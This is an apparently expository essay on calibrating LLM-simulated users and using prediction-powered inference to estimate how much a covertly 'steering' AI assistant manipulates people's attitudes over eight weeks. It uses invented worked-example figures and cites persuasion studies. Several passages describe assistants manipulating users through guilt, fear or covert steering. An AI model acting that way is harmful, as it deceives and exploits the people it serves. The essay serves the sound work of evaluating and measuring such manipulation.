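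*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares people's and models' judgements of whether an argument is persuasive. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both people and models responded to the strongest cues. Beyond those, new content and assertive language swayed people more, while the models gave more weight to formatting and to how closely the argument matched the topic. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

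This is a likely source of arm-dependent error. A simulation would probably understate the effect of an assistant that manipulates people through guilt or fear, and overstate the effect of one that cites impressive-sounding experts. The low agreement also makes the worked example's ρ of 0.35 look optimistic, although the two figures aren't directly comparable. The agreement figure is for judgements of single arguments, while ρ is for attitude change over eight weeks. Some of that change is easy to predict, because people who already hold an extreme view have little room to move further.

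How closely simulated users match real ones depends heavily on their starting views. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), no model could reproduce participants' initial positions. When the models started from their own guesses, their belief changes differed significantly from people's. Some models showed no significant difference, but only when they started from realistic positions, and this is weaker evidence than showing the changes were the same.

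In the worked example, the baseline questionnaire supplies real starting attitudes only for the first session. After that, each counterpart starts where the simulation left it, and according to the paper, these later positions may no longer be realistic. If simulated users moved 0.2 points too far in each steering session and the errors accumulated, the estimate would be 4.8 points too high after 24 sessions, which is more than the 3.7-point standard error of the cohort's own estimate.

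The choice of simulator can also change which assistant appears most persuasive. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) measured people's beliefs during conversations and simulated them with a Bayesian network, which represents beliefs as linked probabilities. Against a naive persuader, the simulated belief shifted by +0.076 with an ordinary language model and by −0.069 with the Bayesian network. The ranking of leading models by persuasiveness also depended on the simulator. A developer comparing five versions of an assistant could therefore pick the wrong one as the safest. A language model judge rated the Bayesian network as more human (81.3 versus 64.7), but this rating of realism doesn't show that its belief changes were more accurate.

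The need for real outcomes is especially clear in research on vulnerable users. For *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues built simulated users from five Reddit posts per person and had each exchange 34 turns with an AI model. Delusion-related language increased among simulated users based on people who had often posted about delusion-related experiences, and stayed stable or declined among the others. The increase was much smaller when the AI adapted its replies to the user's current level of this language, so the AI's behaviour affected the simulated users' language within the simulation.

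Shimgekar and colleagues checked only whether the simulated users wrote like the people they represented. A model imitating someone who writes about paranoia may express more paranoia than that person would.

Real users also get tired and bored, which simulated users will not show unless the evaluators build it in. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had participants edit a series of AI-written summaries while the system tried to learn their preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, two learning methods produced better summaries than no learning after a single round, then stopped improving. With 30 real people, only one method improved over ten rounds, and the researchers doubted that result because everyone in the group had resorted to deleting sentences. If people lose interest within half an hour, boredom is likely to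 affect an eight-week study too.

Most of these comparisons cover a single conversation or sitting. Dou and colleagues leave testing across several sessions to future work, and Kantharuban and Mueller caution that reproducing a past conversation doesn't show that a simulator can predict what the same person will do later.

### Simulating whole experiments

Other researchers have compared the results of whole experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 preregistered survey experiments, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones (r = 0.85) at least as well as people's forecasts did. A later version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects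 and 119,330 participants.

In the comparison of 156 experiments that produced so many false positives, the correlation was only about 0.5, according to Hullman and colleagues. The experiments Cui and colleagues compared came from psychology and management and differed in many ways from Hewitt and colleagues' national surveys, so it is unclear which figure is the better guide to a manipulation trial.

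Both sets of simulations overstated the size of the effects. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because doubling every simulated effect would leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation across experiments measures how well a model distinguishes strong treatments from weak ones. It doesn't measure ρ, which concerns how well the model predicts which people will respond.

The evidence on differences between people is less favourable. *Can AI replace human subjects?*, an earlier version of Cui and colleagues' work covering 154 experiments, found that GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of main effects but only 47.0% of interaction effects, where the effect of one factor depends on another. If an assistant swayed some groups more than others, that would be an interaction effect. Hullman and colleagues add that replication of main effects fell from 77% to 42% in studies of socially sensitive subjects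 such as race and gender. They also cite several studies in which simulated answers varied less than people's.

This narrow spread can exaggerate effect sizes measured in standard deviations, even when the average is right. In the worked example, a real effect of 2 points would be 0.1 standard deviations. The same 2-point effect in the simulation would be 0.2 standard deviations, because simulated outcomes have half the spread.

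A large simulated sample also makes false positives more likely. With 4,120 simulated users in each arm, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so an error that differed by half a point between arms would produce a statistically significant effect even if the assistant had no influence on people.

### The case for better simulators

Some of these weaknesses are specific to particular models and prompts, and researchers have found ways to reduce them. Hullman and colleagues report that Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built a simulation of each. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues used a similar approach for experiments in behavioural economics and reached 88%.

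These results mostly concern what people think or choose at a given time. A simulated user can reproduce someone's opinion of a policy accurately and still fail to predict whether eight weeks of conversation will change it. The worked example measures change, so interviews would probably help less than you would expect from the 85% figure. They might still raise ρ if they covered how people had reacted to arguments in the past.

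Training on experimental data addresses the problem more directly. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In unseen studies, the strongest model's predictions were 36% better aligned with people's responses. Because the training data include responses to different experimental conditions, a model could learn how people react to a treatment as well as how they talk, which might reduce arm-dependent error. Models trained only to imitate users' messages lack that advantage, and in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* none of the four specialised user models matched the best general-purpose one.

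## How does prediction-powered inference correct a simulated estimate?

In the worked example, the simulation alone gives an estimated manipulation effect of 9.8 points, with a margin of error of 0.4. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects this to 3.2 points, with a margin of error of 6.7.

The calculation starts from these averages, all invented:

| Average change in attitude (points) | Steering arm | Unmodified arm | Difference |
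|---|---|---|---|
| Real people in the cohort (60 per arm) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Simulated counterparts of those people | 13.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Simulated counterparts of the baseline pool (4,000) | 12.0 | 2.2 | 9.8 |

The middle row includes only the runs in which a counterpart had the same assistant as its real person.

### Correcting a single average

Take the steering arm first. The team wants to know how far people would move on average if they all used the steering assistant. Write Y for a real person's change in attitude and f for the change in their simulated counterpart. The cohort gives an average Y of 5.0, which is unbiased but imprecise. The pool gives an average f of 12.0, which is precise but describes simulated users. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of data like this:

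PPI estimate = average f in the pool + average of (Y − f) in the cohort

The last term is the *rectifier*. The original paper defines it as f − Y and subtracts it, which gives the same estimate. The real people moved 5.0 points and their simulated counterparts moved 13.0, so the rectifier is −8.0 and the estimate for the steering arm is 12.0 − 8.0 = 4.0.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased. Over many repetitions of the study, the pool term averages E(f), the expected simulated outcome, and the rectifier averages E(Y) − E(f). Their sum therefore averages E(Y), the expected outcome in real people.

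The proof does not depend on how good the simulator is. If a change to the prompt made every steering counterpart move 50 points further, the pool average would rise by 50, the rectifier would fall by 50, and the estimate would stay the same. Replacing f with random numbers would make the estimate noisier but leave it unbiased.

"Unbiased" describes the average over many studies, however, and Hullman and colleagues warn that researchers often forget this. A single cohort can still give a poor estimate of the simulator's error. The precision of the PPI estimate depends on two variances:

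variance = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

Here n is the number of real people in the arm (60) and N is the size of the pool (4,000). Real outcomes have a variance of 20² = 400, and simulated outcomes have a variance of 10² = 100. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is 0.35 × 20 × 10 = 70. The variance of the gap is 400 + 100 − 2 × 70 = 360, and the variance of the estimate is 360/60 + 100/4,000 = 6.025.

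Almost all of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the sample of 60 real people. The gap between a person's outcome and their simulated counterpart's has a standard deviation of 19 points, compared with 20 for the real outcome, so estimating the average gap is only slightly more precise than estimating the average outcome. The rectifier, which is the average gap, is −8.0 points with a margin of error of 4.8.

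Angelopoulos and colleagues developed PPI for machine-learning predictions in fields such as proteomics, astronomy and ecology. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied it to language models that simulate people in experiments. Its study of moral dilemmas produced the 13% gain in effective sample size that Hullman and colleagues report.

### What the proof takes for granted

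The proof does depend on how the team collects its data.

- The cohort and the pool come from the same population. Otherwise E(f) differs between them and no longer cancels. For the reweighting that this may require, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* derives a weighted version of PPI.
- The team settles on a simulator without using the cohort's outcomes. If it trains the model or adjusts the prompt on those outcomes, the counterparts will fit the cohort better than the pool, and the rectifier will understate the error. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points to a variant called Cross-PPI, which splits the data so that no one's prediction comes from a model trained on their own outcome.
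- The same simulator plays both sets of counterparts. Mozer notes that companies often update language models without notice. If that happens after the team has simulated the cohort and before it simulates the pool, the rectifier corrects the wrong model's errors.
- The real outcomes measure what the team cares about. If people misreport their attitudes, the corrected estimate will contain the same error.
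- The people are independent of one another, and there are enough of them for the usual normal approximation. The worked example therefore uses one number per person, the change over eight weeks.

### How much weight to give the simulation

Plain PPI can be less precise than the human data alone. If simulated outcomes are mostly noise, the correction adds that noise to the estimate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a tuning weight, λ:

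PPI++ estimate = average Y in the cohort + λ × (average f in the pool − average f in the cohort)

With λ = 0 this is the human average, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. Because both averages of f have the same expected value, the term in brackets averages zero over repeated studies. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, and the team can choose the λ that gives the smallest variance:

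variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y,f) + λ²(1 + n/N) Var(f)] / n

This is a quadratic in λ. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight:

λ = Cov(Y,f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f))

Substituting that weight back into the formula gives the smallest possible variance:

variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

The factor 1 + n/N accounts for the uncertainty in the pool average, which is also an estimate. In the worked example it is 1.015, so λ = 70/(1.015 × 100) = 0.69. The variance is 12% lower than with the human data alone, about the same reduction as adding 16 people would give. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar result from Krsteski and colleagues, who used 100 human responses in each of two large surveys and raised the effective sample size by up to 14%.

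Here λ is 0.69, even though the simulation's correlation is only 0.35, because λ also corrects for scale and these simulated users vary half as much as people. If they varied as much as people do, λ would be 0.34 and PPI++ would be just as precise.

Plain PPI, which sets λ = 1, would become less precise, though, if the simulated users had a realistic spread. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that λ = 1 improves on the human data only if Cov(Y,f)/Var(f) is at least one half. The ratio is 0.70 in the worked example, but it would be 0.35 with the realistic spread. The margin of error for the manipulation effect would then be 8.2 points, compared with 7.2 for people alone.

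Arbour and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They used two survey experiments, one on organ donation and one on green energy, each comparing opt-in with opt-out wording among 600 participants. GPT-5.4 predicted each participant's choice from a profile of about 127,000 characters. The correlation between predicted and real choices was about 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. With λ = 1, the predictions increased the variance of the estimated effect by 36% and 8%, respectively. With weights fitted to the data, the predictions reduced the variance by 2% and 14%.

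### From two averages to an effect

The manipulation effect is the difference between two averages, so the team corrects each arm with its own rectifier. Plain PPI gives 12.0 − 8.0 = 4.0 in the steering arm and 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 in the unmodified arm, for an effect of 2.8. PPI++ works as follows:

steering arm: 5.0 + 0.69 × (12.0 − 13.0) = 4.3

unmodified arm: 1.0 + 0.69 × (2.2 − 2.0) = 1.1

manipulation effect: 4.3 − 1.1 = 3.2

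Both arms have the same λ here because the example assumes the same spreads and correlation in each. In a real study, λ could easily differ between arms, for instance if the simulator predicted reactions to the steering assistant well but ordinary changes of opinion badly. Using a different λ in each arm doesn't cause bias, because the adjustment in each arm averages zero.

Using one rectifier for both arms causes bias. In the example, the pooled rectifier would be −4.5, the average of −8.0 and −1.0. Adding it to the simulated averages gives 7.5 and −2.3, which differ by 9.8, the same as without any correction. Mozer shows that the bias equals the difference between the arms' average errors, and that a larger cohort doesn't reduce it. Excessive agreeableness could produce errors that differ between arms in this way, so pooling would fail when the correction matters most.

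The calculation can also start from the human estimate of the effect:

4.0 + 0.69 × (9.8 − 11.0) = 3.2

PPI++ uses the simulated effect of 9.8 only by comparing it with 11.0, the simulated effect among the cohort's own counterparts. The steering arm's counterparts moved further than the pool's, which suggests that this arm happened to include people who were slightly easier to move than average. The unmodified arm seems to have drawn people who were slightly harder to move. PPI++ lowers the human estimate by 0.8 points to allow for this. The simulation is therefore used to adjust for which people the team happened to recruit, and its own estimate of how well the assistant manipulates does not influence the result.

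Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive several estimators for experiments that combine people with predictions. In the simpler ones, each pool member has a prediction for one arm only, so a pool of 4,000 would provide 2,000 simulated outcomes per arm. Their *difference-in-predictions* estimator uses predictions for both arms from everyone:

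effect = average of (f with steering − f without) in the pool + steering rectifier − unmodified rectifier

In the worked example this is 9.8 − 8.0 + 1.0 = 2.8, the same as plain PPI, because the team has already simulated the whole pool in both arms. The advantage is in the variance. A counterpart who moves easily with one assistant probably moves easily with the other, so much of the variation between counterparts disappears when the team subtracts one outcome from the other:

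Var(f₁ − f₀) = Var(f₁) + Var(f₀) − 2 Cov(f₁, f₀)

The estimator can also use tuning weights. According to the manual for van Loon and Kanopka's *mixedsubjects* software (2026), the two weights then have to be chosen together because both arms draw on the same pool. The software estimates the weights on one half of the cohort and applies them to the other half, then swaps the halves, so that no one's outcome influences the weight applied to it.

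Difference-in-predictions barely reduces the margin of error in the worked example, because the 60 people in each arm account for nearly all the uncertainty. Even if each counterpart's two outcomes were perfectly correlated, so that the pool added no variance, the margin would still round to 6.7 points. The method helps more when the pool is not much larger than the cohort, or when simulated sessions are expensive.

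| Method | λ | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | none | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 9.4 to 10.2 |
| People alone | 0 | 4.0 ± 7.2 | −3.2 to 11.2 |
| PPI, one rectifier per arm | 1 | 2.8 ± 6.8 | −4.0 to 9.6 |
| PPI++ | 0.69 | 3.2 ± 6.7 | −3.5 to 9.9 |

### Why the precise answer is the wrong one

The margin of 0.4 points leaves out any difference between simulated users and real ones, which the team can estimate directly from the cohort. Counterparts moved 8.0 points too far in the steering arm and 1.0 point too far in the unmodified arm, so the simulation overstates the effect by an estimated 7.0 points. The evidence for this overstatement is borderline, because the estimate has a margin of error of 6.8 points. The PPI++ interval extends to 9.9, so an effect as large as the simulated one is still barely possible. But the team has no basis for saying that the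 effect lies between 9.4 and 10.2. Its best estimate is about a third of that size, and it can't rule out that the assistant has no effect.

A much smaller error would also make the simulated interval unreliable. The simulated effect has a standard error of 0.22 points, so a bias of about half a point would shift the estimate by 2.2 standard errors. With that bias, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 40% of the time.

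Hullman and colleagues take the 40% coverage for labels that were 90% accurate from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023). *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* generated artificial data with a known answer and estimated a regression from the labels. Hullman and colleagues put the resulting bias at roughly 30%.

Even accurate labels can mislead, because accuracy doesn't show which way the errors go. Suppose a model predicts whether each person was persuaded and is right 90% of the time in both arms. If all its mistakes in the steering arm are people wrongly counted as persuaded, the rate there is 10 percentage points too high. If all its mistakes in the other arm are persuaded people it missed, the rate there is 10 points too low, and the estimated effect is 20 points too high.

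Egami and colleagues also tested real collections of text, in which a language model labelled every document and experts labelled 100. On a misinformation task, the model was 77.6% accurate. The share of misinformation estimated from its labels alone was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true share 0.6% of the time. After a correction using the expert labels, the intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, the model was only 56.6% accurate. The corrected intervals were still valid, containing the true share 94.8% of the time, but the typical error was barely lower than for the expert labels alone (4.9 points compared with 5.0).

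Those tests concern labels for documents, but two experiments that Arbour and colleagues analysed show the same danger with simulated people. The "digital twin" method uses a simulation of each participant to predict what they would have chosen under the other wording. It compares that prediction with the participant's real choice, then averages the differences. In the green energy experiment, the real effect of the wording was an increase of about 25 percentage points, but the digital twin method gave a decrease of 20 points, with a standard error of under 4. In the organ donation experiment, it gave a decrease of 28 points, while the human data showed an increase of 4 points that was indistinguishable from zero. The digital twin method also had the smallest standard error of all the methods compared in that experiment.

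### Two other corrections

The correction that Egami and colleagues applied is their own method, *design-based supervised learning*. It gives every person a corrected outcome and then averages these or uses them in a regression. The researchers first train a model, g, to predict real outcomes from simulated ones and any background variables. They do this on separate parts of the data, so that no one's prediction comes from a model trained on their own outcome. For each person they then compute:

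corrected outcome = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

R is 1 if the researchers measured a person's real outcome and 0 if they didn't. π is the probability that the researchers selected that person.

Suppose g is the simulated outcome. Each person had a 60 in 4,120 chance of ending up in the cohort's steering arm, so 1/π is about 68.7. If someone moved 5 points and their simulated counterpart moved 13, the corrected outcome is 13 + 68.7 × (5 − 13), or about −536 points. No individual could move that far on a 100-point scale, but the average of the corrected outcomes over all 4,120 people equals the simulated average plus the rectifier, which is the plain PPI estimate.

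The method is more useful when people had different chances of selection. A team might recruit more people with strong opinions, and dividing by π would correct the imbalance. This works only if the researchers know π and it is above zero for everyone. They control whom they invite but not who accepts, so π is easier to know for documents in an archive than for people in an eight-week study. Training g also partly serves the same purpose as λ, since it can give simulated outcomes little weight when they are uninformative.

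*Plug-in bias correction* models how the simulator's error varies from person to person. Hullman and colleagues attribute the method to Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*. Researchers use the cohort to estimate b(x), the expected value of f − Y for someone with characteristics x. They then subtract b(x) from each pool member's simulated outcome and average the results. If simulated counterparts moved 12 points too far among opponents of the policy and 4 points too far among supporters, the correction would be 12 points for opponents and 4 for supporters.

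This could be valuable to a team that wants to know who is susceptible, but according to Hullman and colleagues, the estimate converges on the true value only if the researchers learn b(x) accurately. PPI requires only the average error, which the worked example's 60 people per arm can estimate to within about 5 points. Using the same people to learn how the error depends on a dozen questionnaire answers would be much harder.

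The simplest model of this kind, from Wang and colleagues, is a straight line that predicts Y from f. The team fits the line in the cohort and applies it to the pool's average f. In the worked example the slope is 70/100 = 0.70, which gives 4.3 points in the steering arm, 1.1 in the unmodified arm, and an effect of 3.2. This matches PPI++ because a least-squares line always passes through the cohort's average f and average Y. The prediction for the pool is therefore the cohort's average Y plus the slope times the difference between the pool's average f and the cohort's. That is the PPI++ estimate with the slope as λ, apart from the factor of 1.015.

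### A survey method from the 1970s

Survey statisticians have used this formula for decades. They often know something about every household from a census or official records, but interview only a sample. Mozer shows that plain PPI for an average is identical to the *difference estimator*, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and that PPI++ corresponds to the *generalised regression estimator*, or GREG. (The *mixedsubjects* manual, however, uses "GREG" for the version with λ = 1.) Angelopoulos and colleagues noted the equivalence with the difference estimator in their first paper. Mozer argues that PPI researchers have made too little use of what survey statisticians learned about these estimators.

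Survey statisticians established that the guarantee comes from how researchers choose the sample and holds for any prediction model. They normally estimate separately within subgroups, which would have prevented the mistake of pooling the rectifier. Under a rule that Neyman published in 1934, researchers with a limited budget sample more heavily from the subgroups where prediction errors vary most. If predictions from simulated users were reliable for committed partisans but erratic for people with weak opinions, a team studying manipulation should recruit more people with weak opinions and weight the results accordingly.

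Under the older approach, researchers also have to state whether the interval is for the effect among the 4,120 people who answered the questionnaire or the effect in the population they came from. The estimate is the same in both cases, but its variance can differ, particularly in a small study where some people respond much more strongly than others.

PPI added support for predictions from models whose inner workings are unknown and for quantities such as medians and logistic regression coefficients, along with convenient software. For the average effect in a randomised experiment, however, Arbour and colleagues argue that researchers don't need a new estimator, because they can run an ordinary regression of the real outcome on the arm, with the simulated outcome as an additional variable. The regression finds the weight automatically, and the variance falls to about 1 − ρ² times its original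 value, almost the same as with PPI++.

This regression doesn't need a baseline pool. It compares the counterparts of the people in each arm with the counterparts of the whole cohort, which is enough to detect an unlucky split between the arms. In the worked example, the margin of error for the average effect would be between 6.7 and 6.9 points if the counterparts' outcomes in the two arms are not negatively correlated, so simulating the other 4,000 people improves it by at most 0.2 points. Without them, the team would simulate 5,760 sessions (120 × 2 × 24) instead of about 198,000.

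A regression also makes it easy to check whether the simulation adds anything to the baseline questionnaire. In the green energy experiment, GPT-5.4's predictions reduced the variance by 14%, as did a simple statistical model based on ten of the participants' earlier survey scores, which GPT-5.4 had selected without seeing any outcomes. Using both reduced it by 16%. In an experiment on an online platform, people's past behaviour reduced the variance by 15.5%, and adding a language model's predictions raised this to 16.4%. The team in the worked example has baseline attitudes for everyone, so it should include them in the regression first and count only the further reduction in variance as a benefit of the simulation.

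## What should simulated users be calibrated against?

Evaluators should calibrate simulated users mainly against the average final outcome in each arm, because the manipulation effect is the difference between those two averages. They can also compare simulated users with real people on how they talk, how much one conversation changes their views, how those views change from week to week, or what they think months later. These comparisons are useful, but a simulator can do well on any of them and still get the effect wrong.

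### From conversation to follow-up

Conversational behaviour, such as how often users push back or reveal something personal, affects what the assistant does. Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic dialogues alongside their human study, and the model used manipulative cues more often in the synthetic ones. They think this is probably because real and synthetic participants interact differently. An evaluator measuring how often an assistant attempts manipulation therefore needs simulated users that behave realistically. But realistic behaviour doesn't show how people respond to those attempts. In the human study, appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, yet people who received them were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's direction.

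The outcome after one session directly tests how people respond to an argument, but the average can hide large differences between them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, people reported their belief after every message from a persuasive model. One group of 44 barely moved (0.04 on a normalised scale), while the other 40 moved by 0.44, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. A simulator that moved everyone by 0.23 would match the overall average but almost no individual's change. A match after one open conversation is also weak evidence of a match over eight weeks of covert persuasion, because Velez and colleagues found a tenfold difference between the two.

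Weekly measurements show whether an effect builds up, levels off or fades. Suppose real people move half a point a week, while simulated users jump 4 points in the first week and stay there. After eight weeks both have moved 4 points, but a sixteen-week forecast based on the simulation could be 4 points too low. Weekly data can reveal this kind of error, but only roughly in a small cohort. In the worked example, each weekly estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points if weekly answers vary between people as much as final ones do.

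The final outcome already reflects how often the topic came up, how people reacted and what they forgot, so the team doesn't have to assume anything about how those combine. It must compare simulated and human outcomes separately in each arm, because errors that differ between arms don't cancel.

A delayed follow-up, after people have stopped using the assistant, shows whether its influence lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants 5 to 10 months after a single conversation, and 2,782 rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. If a 4-point effect in the worked example shrank in the same proportion as Hackenburg's, only 0.6 points would remain, which is far too small to detect with a cohort of 120.

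Follow-ups are also hard to simulate. A language model with the old transcripts in its prompt still has access to every detail, and if it is told that ten months have passed, its answers only reflect its prediction of how people forget. To estimate the lasting effect, a team needs real follow-up answers and a separate rectifier for them, because the simulator's error months later may be quite different from its error in week eight.

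### Right about people, wrong about the effect

A simulator can predict differences between people perfectly and still get the manipulation effect wrong. It can also get the effect right while predicting nothing about individuals. This small example, separate from the main one, has three people in each arm:

| Change in attitude (points) | Steering arm | Unmodified arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
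| Real people | −5, 5, 15 (average 5) | −9, 1, 11 (average 1) | 4 |
| Simulator A | 3, 13, 23 (average 13) | −8, 2, 12 (average 2) | 11 |
| Simulator B | 10, −5, 10 (average 5) | 6, −9, 6 (average 1) | 4 |

Simulator A reproduces the variation between people exactly, so its simulation correlation (ρ) is 1 in both arms. But it adds 8 points to everyone in the steering arm and 1 point in the other arm, which makes the effect 7 points too large. Simulator B has the right average in each arm, but its ρ is zero.

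Simulator B is clearly better without a correction, but A is better with PPI because its error is the same for everyone in an arm, and a handful of real people would be enough to measure it. If the worked example had a simulator like A, the 60 people in each arm would give about the same precision as following 4,060, whereas simulator B would add nothing to the human data.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2025) reports a similar result from simulating answers to a real survey of what Americans eat. Models fine-tuned on earlier answers to the survey were off by 7% on average daily calories, while models prompted with a persona based on each person's earlier answers were off by 82%. After a PPI++ correction with 100 real answers, both estimates were within 4% of the truth, but the persona method raised the effective sample size by 14% and fine-tuning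 by only 3%.

A team that plans to use PPI should therefore choose a simulator with a high ρ on the final outcome within each arm, and let the rectifier correct the average error. It should not choose the simulator whose effect is closest to the cohort's. The cohort's estimate has a margin of 7.2 points, so the closest match could easily be luck, and choosing on that basis would use the cohort's outcomes twice.

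### Attitudes, choices and ratings by a model

The team also has to decide what to measure. Self-reported attitude is the easiest option, since the question takes seconds, simulated users can answer it too, and a 100-point scale registers small changes. But people may change their opinion without changing what they do.

A simulator that predicts whose opinion will change may not predict who will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and their effects on support for a petition were uncorrelated with their effects on signing it (r = 0.05). In a second study, with eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared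 with 24 for a strategy that combined all the others. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who did.

These correlations are imprecise. With 15 conditions, the measured correlation could be near zero even if the true one were about 0.5, and the eight strategies led to similar numbers of signatures. But a developer comparing five assistants couldn't assume that the one with the largest effect on attitudes also has the largest effect on behaviour.

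Real choices avoid this problem. Participants in those studies counted as having signed only if they entered their name and e-mail address on a separate website. But a yes-or-no outcome contains less information. With 60 people per arm, the margin of error for a difference in signing rates could be as large as 18 percentage points. The average effect in the second study was 19.7 points, and the team in the worked example would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it.

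Simulated choices are also less realistic than simulated opinions, because a simulated user gives up nothing when it "donates" its bonus. PPI can correct for that on average, provided the cohort faces the real choice and the counterparts face a simulated version of it. For the worked example, attitude is the better primary outcome, with a real choice in the final week as a secondary one. The team would then have to describe its main result as an effect on attitudes, not behaviour.

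Asking people whether the assistant misled them is not a good substitute. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

The cheapest measure is a rating from a judge, another language model that reads the transcripts. Automated persuasion scores can differ a great deal between methods. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published methods on the same fifteen models. Some used a judge, while others used a simulated person's stated belief or a rule, such as whether the simulated person made a payment. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable methods was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one method, and Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two and last on another.

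This isn't evidence against judges in particular, because the disagreement seemed to depend more on the task than on the type of score. Some of it came from refusals. The researchers scored these as zero, so a model that declines to manipulate looks unpersuasive even if it would be very persuasive when it complied.

The evidence on judges is mixed. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tested a judge on real debates in which users mark the replies that changed their view, and the judge scored those replies higher. But the test only measured whether the judge ranked replies correctly. Adding ten points to every score would not have changed the result, so the judge could still be wrong about the average in each arm. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, every model became more resistant to persuasion when asked to judge as an outside observer, so a judge and a simulated user could disagree about the same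 conversation even if the same model plays both.

If a judge's score is the outcome, the judge also needs to be checked against human annotations. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowdworkers, plus others from experts and their own team, to test whether their judge could recognise manipulative cues. Because the test conversations were about public policy, the researchers used the judge only on the public policy part of their study. Their approach is a good template for measuring how often an assistant uses such cues.

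A judge of persuasiveness is harder to check, because people disagree about what is persuasive. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), raters' agreement was only 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the overall ranking of the 22 debaters was stable. A better standard is whether the person in the conversation changed their mind, as in *Ψ-Bench*.

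The check also has to cover real transcripts from both arms. If the judge rates the cohort's transcripts and the simulated ones, a rectifier computed from the difference would remove the simulator's error but leave the judge's, because the "real" outcomes would also be the judge's scores.

### Pairing real people with counterparts

PPI needs a simulated counterpart for every person in the cohort. The team must make these counterparts the same way as the simulated users in the pool, because the correction relies on the two groups' simulated averages differing only by chance.

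In the worked example, the team ensures this by drawing the cohort at random and building every counterpart from the baseline questionnaire alone. The draw is no longer random if many of those selected decline to take part. To avoid this, the team can ask at the start who would be willing to do the full eight weeks and include only those people in either group. The result then applies only to people willing to take part in such a study.

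The baseline questionnaire has to collect everything the simulator needs, so it should cover more than age, education and party. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet survey, personas based on demographics alone raised the effective sample size by 6%, while personas that also included what the person had eaten on an earlier day raised it by 14%. On a question about the Supreme Court, earlier answers to *different* questions didn't help. For a study of persuasion, useful questions might cover the person's current view, how firmly they hold it and what they normally use AI for. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used an AI assistant to have it write a summary of their preferences, which they brought to the new platform. A team could ask for the same summary at baseline, as long as it asks both the pool and the cohort.

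### Why invented personas don't work

If a language model invented the 4,000 people, the team couldn't measure the simulator's error on them, because invented people have no real outcomes. Inventing them would be much cheaper than using the pool's questionnaires, and the team could measure the error on the cohort's simulated counterparts and apply it to the invented users. That would work only if the invented users resembled the population in every way that affects how much they change.

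Suppose the invented users are a little more agreeable than the real pool's counterparts and move 15.0 points in the steering arm instead of 12.0, with no difference in the unmodified arm. The PPI++ estimate of the manipulation effect would rise from 3.2 to 5.2 points. The confidence interval would be as narrow as before, and inventing more people wouldn't correct the error. Reweighting could fix an imbalance in age or party, but not in agreeableness unless the team had measured that trait in both groups.

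Personas can seem realistic individually and still misrepresent a population. Kantharuban and Mueller generated new users with CUE, which had learned from about 170,000 past conversations, and compared their writing style with that of people in another study. By a strict standard of similarity, 81% of the generated conversations resembled at least one human conversation, but only 69% of the human conversations resembled a generated one, so the generated users were mostly believable but left out some kinds of people. They caution that the mix of conversations CUE learned from may not match the people in a particular study.

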